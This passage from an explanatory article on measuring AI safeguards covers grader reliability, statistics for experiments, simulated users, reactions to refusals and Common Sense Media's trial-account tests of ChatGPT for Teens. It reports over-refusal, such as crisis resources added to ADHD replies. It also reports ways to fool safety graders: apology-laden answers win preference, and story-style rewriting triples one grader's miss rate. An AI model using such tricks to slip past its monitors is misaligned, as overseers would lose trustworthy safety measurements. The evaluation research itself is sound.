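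Afrasyab's study had a similar overlap. The cautious prompt told models to avoid definite answers when the evidence was insufficient, and the grader's criteria penalised such answers. The prompt also made models use headings such as "evidence missing", which the grader might have rewarded regardless of what came under them.

To check this, Afrasyab added two more prompts with the same headings. One simply asked whether the information was sufficient and requested an answer, and the other ordered the model to commit to a definite answer. On a smaller set of questions, the grader marked these shares of answers as overconfident:

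| Prompt | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.7% |
| Headings only | 37.7% |
| Headings and instruction to be cautious | 22.9% |
| Headings and order to commit | 79.8% |

The last prompt didn't score well, so the grader can't have been rewarding the headings alone. The headings account for 9.0 points of the 23.8-point fall, and the instruction to be cautious accounts for the other 14.8. The models did behave differently, but doctors would have to judge whether the new behaviour was better.

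### Choosing graders and hiding the versions

Small graders cost less to run, but they can overlook severe failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with GPT-5. A grader with 4 billion parameters gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated high or critical. Graders with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%. GPT-5 isn't a perfect reference, since it downgraded about 4% of these failures when it graded them a second time.

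A more capable grader is not always harder to fool. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 graders on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic answer almost every time. Across the graders, the apology shifted preferences by up to 98%. One small model, Command R, tended to choose the answer without the apology.

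The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate against a different model by at most about 15 points. That is still enough to reverse a close comparison. The order of the answers mattered even more for some graders. Claude 3 Haiku's preferences shifted by 29 points towards whichever answer came second. All 11 graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that they will.

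The developer should therefore remove version names, shuffle the answers and show each pair in both orders. The grader may still favour the new version if it apologises more. The developer can measure this effect by adding an apology to some of the old version's replies and having the grader score them again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining the verdicts of several carefully chosen graders reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They also found that agreement with human raters didn't guarantee that a grader would resist such influences, since a grader that rewards apologies can still choose the safe answer when most safe answers in the sample contain one.

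### Checking graders against experts

Before comparing a grader with experts, the developer should check whether the experts agree with one another. Raw agreement can look high by chance. Suppose two clinicians each approve 80 of 100 replies and agree on 74. If they had decided independently, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% anyway. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

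κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The second clinician rejected only 7 of the 20 replies that the first rejected. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, but nobody can calculate their kappa without knowing how often each one objected.

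Raw agreement is especially misleading when bad answers are rare. In a small pilot by Reynolds, an automated grader agreed with Reynolds's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of 54 answers, depending on the label. But Reynolds had labeled 46 of the answers compliant with policy, so a grader that always wrote "compliant" would have agreed with him on 85%. The automated grader agreed with none of his labels on the answers he considered risky.

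Afrasyab reports a larger case, in which a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, re-marked the medical answers and agreed with the first grader on 67% of them, a kappa of 0.19. The first grader marked 1,147 answers unsafe that the second marked safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The benefit of the cautious prompt was 24.7 points under the first grader and 13.1 under the second.

Doctors then rated some of the answers without seeing the name of the model, the prompt or the graders' verdicts, though an answer's headings could have revealed that it came from the cautious prompt. In a sample of 120, they rated 6.7% of answers unsafe, while the first grader had flagged 44%. In another sample, two doctors agreed with the second grader on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. If so few answers were unsafe to begin with, a real fall of 24.7 points is hard to believe.

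The human raters also needed checking. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of the disputed answers because that doctor had called 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the earlier sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. A developer can catch careless or inconsistent raters by having them rate some answers more than once.

### How grader errors distort a comparison

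Graders, like safeguards, have misses and false alarms. These errors can create an improvement out of nothing if they change between versions.

Suppose 20% of answers are harmful in both the old and new versions of a product, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of good answers. The new version writes in a warmer style, and the grader now catches only half of the harmful answers.

| | Old version | New version |
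|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20% | 20% |
| Share of harmful answers that the grader catches | 80% | 50% |
| Share of good answers that it wrongly flags | 5% | 5% |
| Measured harm | 20% | 14% |

For the old version, measured harm is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20, which is correct only because the misses and false alarms cancel out. For the new version, it is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14. The developer can report a 30% reduction in harm even though the new version's answers are as harmful as the old version's.

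*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for 100 answers rewritten in other styles, which human raters confirmed were still as harmful or harmless as before. When the answers read like stories, the miss rate of HarmBench's own grader rose from 12% to 36%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. If 20% of a product's answers were harmful, that grader would label 35% of all answers harmful in their original style, but 24% if they were written as stories. For Llama Guard 3, a grader from Meta, the share would rise from 29% to 34%. Each error rate comes from only 50 answers, so the small changes in Llama Guard's error rates may be due to chance, but the tripling of the HarmBench grader's miss rate probably isn't.

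If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Measured harm m is then

m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (m − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the example, the correction gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 20% for the old version and (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 20% for the new one, correctly showing no improvement.

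To estimate s and f, experts have to label some of the answers that the grader has marked, and they need to do this for each version. Reusing the old version's rates gives an estimate of (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 12%, for the new version. Harm then appears to fall by 40%, so the correction has made the false improvement larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can even reverse which of two models looks better. In its test on biology exam questions, s − f for one grader was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's, which means the grader could barely tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones.

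Correcting a grader's results for both prompts with a single set of error rates can give an impossible answer, as it does with Afrasyab's figures. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers, the first grader flagged all six that most of the doctors considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 45% of the rest. Applying these rates to the whole study puts unsafe answers at 8% under the ordinary prompt and minus 37% under the cautious one. The negative figure means that 45% was too high for the cautious answers. The grader probably wrongly flagged a smaller share of them, which would explain some of the cautious prompt's apparent benefit.

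The correction also adds uncertainty, because the experts label only a sample of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose in the example that the grader marks 1,000 answers from each version, and the experts label 100 harmful and 100 good ones from each. The margin of error is about 6 points for the old version and 10 for the new one, whose style makes it harder for the grader to tell harmful answers from good ones. This check would be too small for the developer of the crisis referral, who wanted to detect a fall of five points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find which kind of label reduces the uncertainty most. Here it would be labels on good answers, because most of the uncertainty from the experts' sample comes from false alarms.

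### Combining the scores

The single average score that developers like to report can hide a trade-off between misses and false alarms. In this hypothetical example, three versions of the crisis referral are each right 90% of the time when tested on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations. The last two columns show what would happen in 100,000 real conversations if 100 of them were dangerous.

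| Version | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10 | 9,990 |
| B | 2% | 18% | 2 | 17,982 |
| C | 18% | 2% | 18 | 1,998 |

Version B prevents 16 more misses than version C but causes 15,984 more false alarms, or 999 for each miss prevented. B is better if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and C is better if it is less. Averaging the two rates gives B and C the same score, which assumes, without any discussion, that a miss is exactly 999 times as bad. The developer should publish both rates and say how it weighs them. How bad a false alarm is depends partly on how users react to it.

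As in Gringras's scaffold tests, the average across models also hides large differences. These are the changes under Afrasyab's cautious prompt, in percentage points:

| Model | Fall in overconfident answers | Fall in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |

A hospital using GPT-5.5 might want the prompt, but a hospital using Gemini would lose most of its correct diagnoses by adding it. The first column comes from the grader that flagged too many answers, so the gains are probably smaller than they look.

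Some scoring systems have a middle category, and someone has to decide what score it gets. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models on safety tests that give 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. On HarmBench, the ambiguous category includes answers that neither comply nor clearly refuse. Small models often produce gibberish or go off topic, and GPT-4o gave a score of 0.5 to 55% of answers from the 16 models that two graders marked. The triage tests had a similar problem with same-day advice, because their scale had no level for it.

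Suppose harmful answers score 0, ambiguous answers 0.5 and safe answers 1. A model that gives 10% harmful, 80% ambiguous and 10% safe answers averages 0.50. A second model that gives 45% harmful and 55% safe answers averages 0.55, so it looks safer even though it gives four and a half times as many harmful answers. If ambiguous answers counted as safe, the first model would average 0.90 and the second would still average 0.55.

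Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings counting ambiguous answers as harmful, as safe and as something in between, and also leaving them out. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rank averaged 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, where GPT-4o labelled only 6% of answers ambiguous, the gap averaged less than one place.

They suggest reporting the share of ambiguous answers, along with a score that multiplies the average by the share of clear ones. Reporting the share is the better suggestion, because the adjusted score would penalise harmless nonsense more heavily than harmful advice. In the example above, it would be 0.10 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. Publishing the shares of harmful, ambiguous and safe answers avoids this problem.

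### Validating a tool without known right answers

Sometimes there are no expert labels to check a grader against. A Norwegian public agency that wants to compare chatbots for its own services may find no safety test in Norwegian, and may not be able to afford to commission one. Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit for this situation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot about a set scenario, and an automated grader rates the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for the safest outcome. The tool converts the average rating to a score out of 100.

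With no right answers to check the scores against, the researchers looked for three signs that the score depends on the chatbot. First, the score should separate models known to differ in safety, so they compared ordinary models with copies that had their ability to refuse removed. When the two larger models served as simulated user and grader, a randomly chosen test of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen test of its altered copy at least 89% of the time.

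Second, the tested model should affect the score more than the choice of grader or simulated user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested model's influence was 0.52, the simulated user's was 0.28, and the grader's was 0.25. Each figure leaves out the variation that the other two factors explain, so they don't add up to 1. The simulated user also had to suit the models, because GPT-5 in that role pushed even the safe models into so many failures that the differences between them nearly vanished.

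Third, the score should stay stable when the test is run again. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The second gap is smaller partly because the nine runs are among the ten. If single runs vary by 8.3 points, the average of ten new runs would typically be off by two or three points.

Gautam and colleagues say that passing these checks doesn't prove that a score reflects safety in real use. A tool that only counted refusals would probably pass all three, because the altered models differ from the originals in how often they refuse. The agency would still need local experts to decide whether the scenarios and criteria cover the harms it cares about. The first check might be stronger if it also included a model that refuses everything, which a good tool should mark down.

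The researchers then compared two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% compared with 22.8%). In the language scenarios, however, its rate of critical failures was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. Borealis scored only 43.7 out of 100 overall, so an agency could reasonably reject both.

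## Testing with people

The developer of the crisis referral can now tell which version gives better replies, and roughly how much to trust the scores. It still doesn't know whether anybody would ring the number. To find out, it has to show the referral to people and record what they do. It also needs a second group that sees something else, because some people would have rung a helpline anyway.

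### Designing the experiment

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the safeguard. If people chose for themselves, cautious people might be more likely to switch it on, and the developer would mistake the effects of their caution for effects of the safeguard. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

The participants should resemble the people the safeguard is for. Recruitment sites such as Prolific can supply hundreds of paid adults within a day, but few of them will be in crisis, and people in crisis may read a message differently. The developer could instead recruit people with recent suicidal thoughts, as Coppersmith and colleagues did for ResourceBot, and have clinicians available.

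The control group should see whatever the safeguard would replace. For a warning about mixing medicines, that could be the same chatbot without the warning. When testing a new referral for people in danger, the developer can't ethically leave the control group without one, so it should compare the new referral with the present one. The two versions should otherwise be identical. If only the new referral comes in a bright red box, the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the box.

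Participants can bring their own problems or act out one that the researchers supply. Results are easier to compare when everyone works on the same assigned problem, but nothing happens to participants who get it wrong, whereas their own problems have real stakes.

The developer should record behaviour as close to the harm as possible. Tapping the helpline number is better evidence than saying "I would call", and speaking to a counsellor is better still. The developer should also register one main outcome before the experiment starts, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

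The analysis should include everyone who started, even those who gave up. Suppose 100 people see a long new referral; 40 close the app, and 24 of the other 60 contact the helpline. Another 100 people see the current, shorter referral; 5 close the app, and 30 of the other 95 contact the helpline. The new referral does worse among everyone who saw a referral (24% compared with 30%), although it looks better if the analysis counts only the people who stayed (40% compared with 32%).

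### How many people to recruit

Suppose 5% of people choose a dangerous combination of medicines when they use a chatbot without a warning, and the developer hopes that a warning will reduce this to 3%. With n people in each group, the measured difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard error of

SE = √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / n] = √(0.0766 / n)

By the usual convention, the developer treats a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, only half of all experiments would reach the threshold. For 80% of them to reach it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

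n = 2.8² × 0.0766 / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

The developer therefore needs about 1,500 people in each group, or 3,000 altogether. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 5% to 3%. This chance is called the experiment's power. One experiment in five would still miss the fall.

Detecting smaller effects or rarer harms takes far more people. To detect a fall from 5% to 4%, the developer would need about 6,700 people per group. To detect a 40% relative reduction, it would need about 15,600 per group if the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, but only 90 if it fell from 50% to 30%. Developers therefore have a reason to measure something more common than the harm, such as forgetting what the warning said, although people can remember a warning and still ignore it.

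A small experiment can also exaggerate a real effect. With 300 people per group, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a measured fall must be at least 3.1 points to be statistically significant. If the true fall is 2 points, about a quarter of experiments will reach that threshold, and all of those will overstate the fall by more than half. If developers publish only their successes, all the results readers see will be exaggerated.

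### Medical decisions with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK took part. They read medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and had to work out what the condition might be, such as anaemia or gallstones, and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

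The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named the right condition 94.9% of the time but recommended a correct action only 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Without a control group, a developer could have claimed that its chatbot led about four in ten people to the right decision. The claim would have been true but misleading, because people who used their usual sources did at least as well.

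The two measures also point to different problems. On their own, the models identified the conditions with 94.9% accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when people used them. Raising the models' own score to 100% would probably have helped few of these participants. The models were much worse at choosing what to do, so even someone who gave them every fact and followed their advice would often have made the wrong decision.

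The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed. The researchers also concluded that existing tests and simulated interactions fail to predict these difficulties, so a developer that tested with simulated patients instead of people could have missed them.

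The participants made decisions about invented patients, and might have taken more care over their own symptoms. The models are also old. Newer ones often ask the patient to check or report something, as they did in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage tests, which might bring out facts that these participants left out. A developer could test this by giving one group an ordinary chatbot and another group the same chatbot instructed to ask about missing symptoms before giving advice.

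### How well simulated users match people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated users instead. Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people on tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each task, a customer wants something such as a refund or a different flight, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records.

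Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then put 31 language models in that role. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to provide all the details at once, while people left some out. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the human customers, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

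Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But with these participants the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

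Regression to the mean may explain part of the first gap. Seshadri and colleagues chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them five times out of five, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five 17% of the time. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the second gap, because rerunning those tasks with simulated users would tend to move the 60% up towards the overall average of about 68%, not down to 39%. Both gaps are uncertain because each level had only three tasks.

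The simulated users also matched some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer that tested only with simulated users would not have seen that the agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

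Errors like these can reverse a comparison between two safeguards. Suppose referral A catches 95% of users who say outright that they are in danger, but only 10% of those who hint at it. Referral B asks a question when the user's meaning is unclear, and catches 85% of the first group and 60% of the second. If simulated users in danger say so outright in 90% of conversations, A catches 86.5% of those conversations and B catches 82.5%. If real users in danger say so outright in only 40%, A catches 44% and B catches 70%.

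Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. They warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, so the developer of a crisis referral would need its own comparison with people.

### What people think of refusals

If a refusal annoys people, they may switch to a product with weaker safeguards. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared full answers with four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer to help with a related topic, and a partial answer that gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. The 480 American participants each rated eight pairs of requests and replies, and had to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each request.

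All four kinds of refusal got worse ratings than a full answer. Of the four, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. For example, if a full answer scored 6 out of 7 and a flat refusal scored 3, a partial answer would score more than 4.5.

Participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive, so a developer that followed only the ratings would remove the safeguard. Ratings could help a developer choose between refusals that protect people equally well, but Zheng and colleagues did not test how well each one protects. The partial answers also included no notice that anything had been left out. Someone who asks about mixing two medicines and gets a vague, friendly reply might conclude there is nothing to worry about.

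People may react differently when an AI system refuses repeatedly. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the other responses were correct and half were false. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, while others saw refusals with a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

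With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The researchers also tested the difference between the two gains directly and found it statistically significant. Without that test, the contrast would not prove that reasons help less when refusals are frequent.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. The refusals themselves account for nearly all of that drop, since replacing two of 18 average responses with ones rated 1.91 lowers the average by

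(2 / 18) × (3.38 − 1.91) ≈ 0.16

So there is no sign that the refusals made people less satisfied with the other 16 responses, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the system at the end. A developer that asked people only at the end would miss a serious problem that asking about each refusal would reveal.

Both experiments measured opinions. Participants couldn't rephrase a request, try another chatbot or act on what they had read, so the results don't show which kind of refusal keeps people safer.

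### What people do with permission prompts

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, 143 of 1,053 paid testers blocked a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about dangerous commands. If they had known that, they would probably have looked for one.

The company also ran auto mode, its automated replacement for the prompts, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so if they had reviewed everything it let through, just as attentively, the total blocked would have risen only to 943.

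This comparison counts only misses, so a fair test would also include harmless commands that look alarming. The decline in blocking over a session, from about 17% to about 5%, is hard to interpret. People may have paid less attention as they saw more prompts, or those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly deciding whether each tester sees the dangerous command early or late.

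Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most prompts are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If only 3% of commands deserved rejection, perfectly careful users would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, so they read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because it is a bad way to do the job, even if it isn't dangerous.

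### Stand-in tasks, role-play and novelty

A safeguard can do well in a study because the task was easier than the real one. Studies of whether an AI system's explanations help people make decisions have often given participants a stand-in task, such as predicting what the AI would decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues found that neither results on such tasks nor people's trust in a system and preference for it predicted how well they made the actual decisions. A developer makes the same mistake if it quizzes people on what a warning means and assumes that those who pass will obey it.

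Role-play causes a different problem, because people have less to lose. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues tested whether people would log in to a bank's website when its security signs were missing or the browser displayed a warning. Participants who were playing a role behaved less securely than those who used their own accounts. Role-play can therefore make people look more careless than they are. It can also hide a real improvement, if participants ignore both the old warning and the new one because they have nothing at stake. Several of the studies above have this weakness, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, whose customers had no real orders to lose.

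People may also notice a new warning only because it is new. Suppose 20% of people heed the current warning, which they have seen for months, and 35% heed a redesigned one the first time they see it. After a month, only 20% might heed the redesigned one too. A developer who tested people in a single session would measure a 15-point gain that doesn't last. The developer can check for this by running the experiment for several weeks and reporting the last week separately. This usually requires an A/B test on the live product. The developer could also show a third group the old words in a new design. If that version does just as well at first, the new wording probably isn't responsible for the gain.

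### When people misjudge the benefit

Asking people whether a tool helps them is easy, but they have to guess what would have happened without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks, 246 in all, on software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task.

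Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The programmers also reported the measured time for each task themselves, but it is much easier to say how long a task took than how long it would have taken with different tools. The researchers also had screen recordings of much of the work. The size of the slowdown is less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

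These results are now out of date, and METR's attempt to update them had a different problem. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

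METR considers these estimates unreliable because more programmers than before refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It thinks AI probably helps these programmers more than it did in early 2025, and that the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates. The first trial may have had a milder version of the problem. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back some important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI.

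Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% overall. If the programmer leaves two of the three tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial includes only eight tasks and measures a saving of about 6%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks never entered the experiment.

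Some programmers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. A test of a safeguard can lose participants in the same way. If a strict filter drives away the people it annoys most, those who remain may honestly report that it doesn't bother them. The developer should record who declined to take part and who dropped out of each group, and ask them why.

In May, METR (2026) described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It said their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. A developer can still ask people whether they understood a referral or found it patronising, but should not rely on them to say whether the safeguard worked. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures.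 Some were probably right, since the check could reject a valid solution. But a customer can also leave a friendly conversation believing a refund is coming when the agent never issued it.

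## Testing the live product with trial accounts

The developer of the crisis referral can run experiments because it controls the product. A school, a regulator or an advocacy group usually can't switch a safeguard on and off, but it can open accounts, write to the chatbot as a certain kind of user might, and record what happens. This tests the whole product, including messages it sends to other people, such as alerts to a parent's phone. Outsiders have few other ways to check whether those alerts arrive.

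In 2026 Common Sense Media used trial accounts to test ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August. The product is a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI switches on within ChatGPT for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI rejected the findings, and the dispute shows how much test results can depend on the way testers set up their accounts.

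### Setting up the accounts

Testers should write their prompts before they open any accounts, and send the same ones each time. A tester who improvises may push harder on the version they expect to fail. Publishing the questions in advance also helps. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how long parental alerts take to arrive and how often OpenAI's systems fail to send them, so critics can't say the group thought of alerts only after finding a problem with them.

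Experts should decide what each prompt requires before anyone sees a reply. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of Common Sense Media's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. If they had judged the prompts and replies together, a warm, fluent reply might have led them to think no referral was necessary.

Testers need to record each account's registered age, whether it is free or paid, its settings, when a parent linked to it, and every earlier conversation. They should repeat the test on several accounts, because conversations on the same account may not be independent if the product uses earlier ones when it responds.

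Finally, they should show the company a draft. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, companies can correct facts but can't approve or edit the findings. In this case, OpenAI's review brought out an important fact about parental alerts. But testing had ended on 28 September and the report came out on 7 October, which left little time to repeat any tests. Testers should leave a few weeks between the draft and publication so they can test the company's explanation.

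### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers between 13 July and 17 August. After the launch, between 25 August and 28 September, it sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account. These are the results for the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

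| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals, or about 52 of the 201. It fell well short of Common Sense Media's minimum standard of 95% for clear disclosures of a crisis, which would allow about ten misses in a set this size.

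The evidence that the launch made referrals worse is much weaker. Before the launch, ChatGPT had missed about 46 of the same prompts, about six fewer than after it. That is a change of 3 points, with a margin of error of about 8 if the prompts were independent. The fall in hotline numbers is larger, at 10 points with a margin of about 9. But many of the prompts belonged to sequences on a single topic, so there were fewer than 201 independent cases.

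The changes also differed greatly by topic. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, the share with any resource stayed at 88%. ChatGPT's handling of particular topics seems to have changed.

These figures depend on what counts as a resource. A reply that only urged a teenager to tell their mother immediately would count as a miss, although that may be the best first step for some 13-year-olds. The definition may also exaggerate false alarms. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT included one in its replies to 27 of them. If some of those replies merely suggested seeing a doctor about ADHD, few people would object to them.

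Far fewer replies contained a question after the launch, a change that referral rates don't measure. Before it, virtually all replies to the 201 prompts had one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Replies were also about half as long, which Common Sense Media welcomed, but they were harder to read. On the matched prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. The organization's clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice to be sound.

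Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from any change in the underlying model, because it compared one period with a later one. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, so some of the later replies may have come from a different model. The testers could have addressed this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. Suppose the share of replies with a hotline had fallen from 40% to 32% on adult accounts. Then 8 of the 10 points lost on teen accounts would probably have been lost even without the teen settings, which would account for only the other 2. This assumes that a new model would affect both kinds of account equally.

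The group also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. The omission matters little for hotlines, since a reply either contains the number or doesn't, but it matters more for a vague category such as "general medical resource". All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice conversations. ChatGPT's memory was on, so earlier test conversations may have influenced later replies.

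### Why the new accounts produced no alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, two in a suicide or self-harm crisis and two with eating disorders, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that this test used 607 prompts. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

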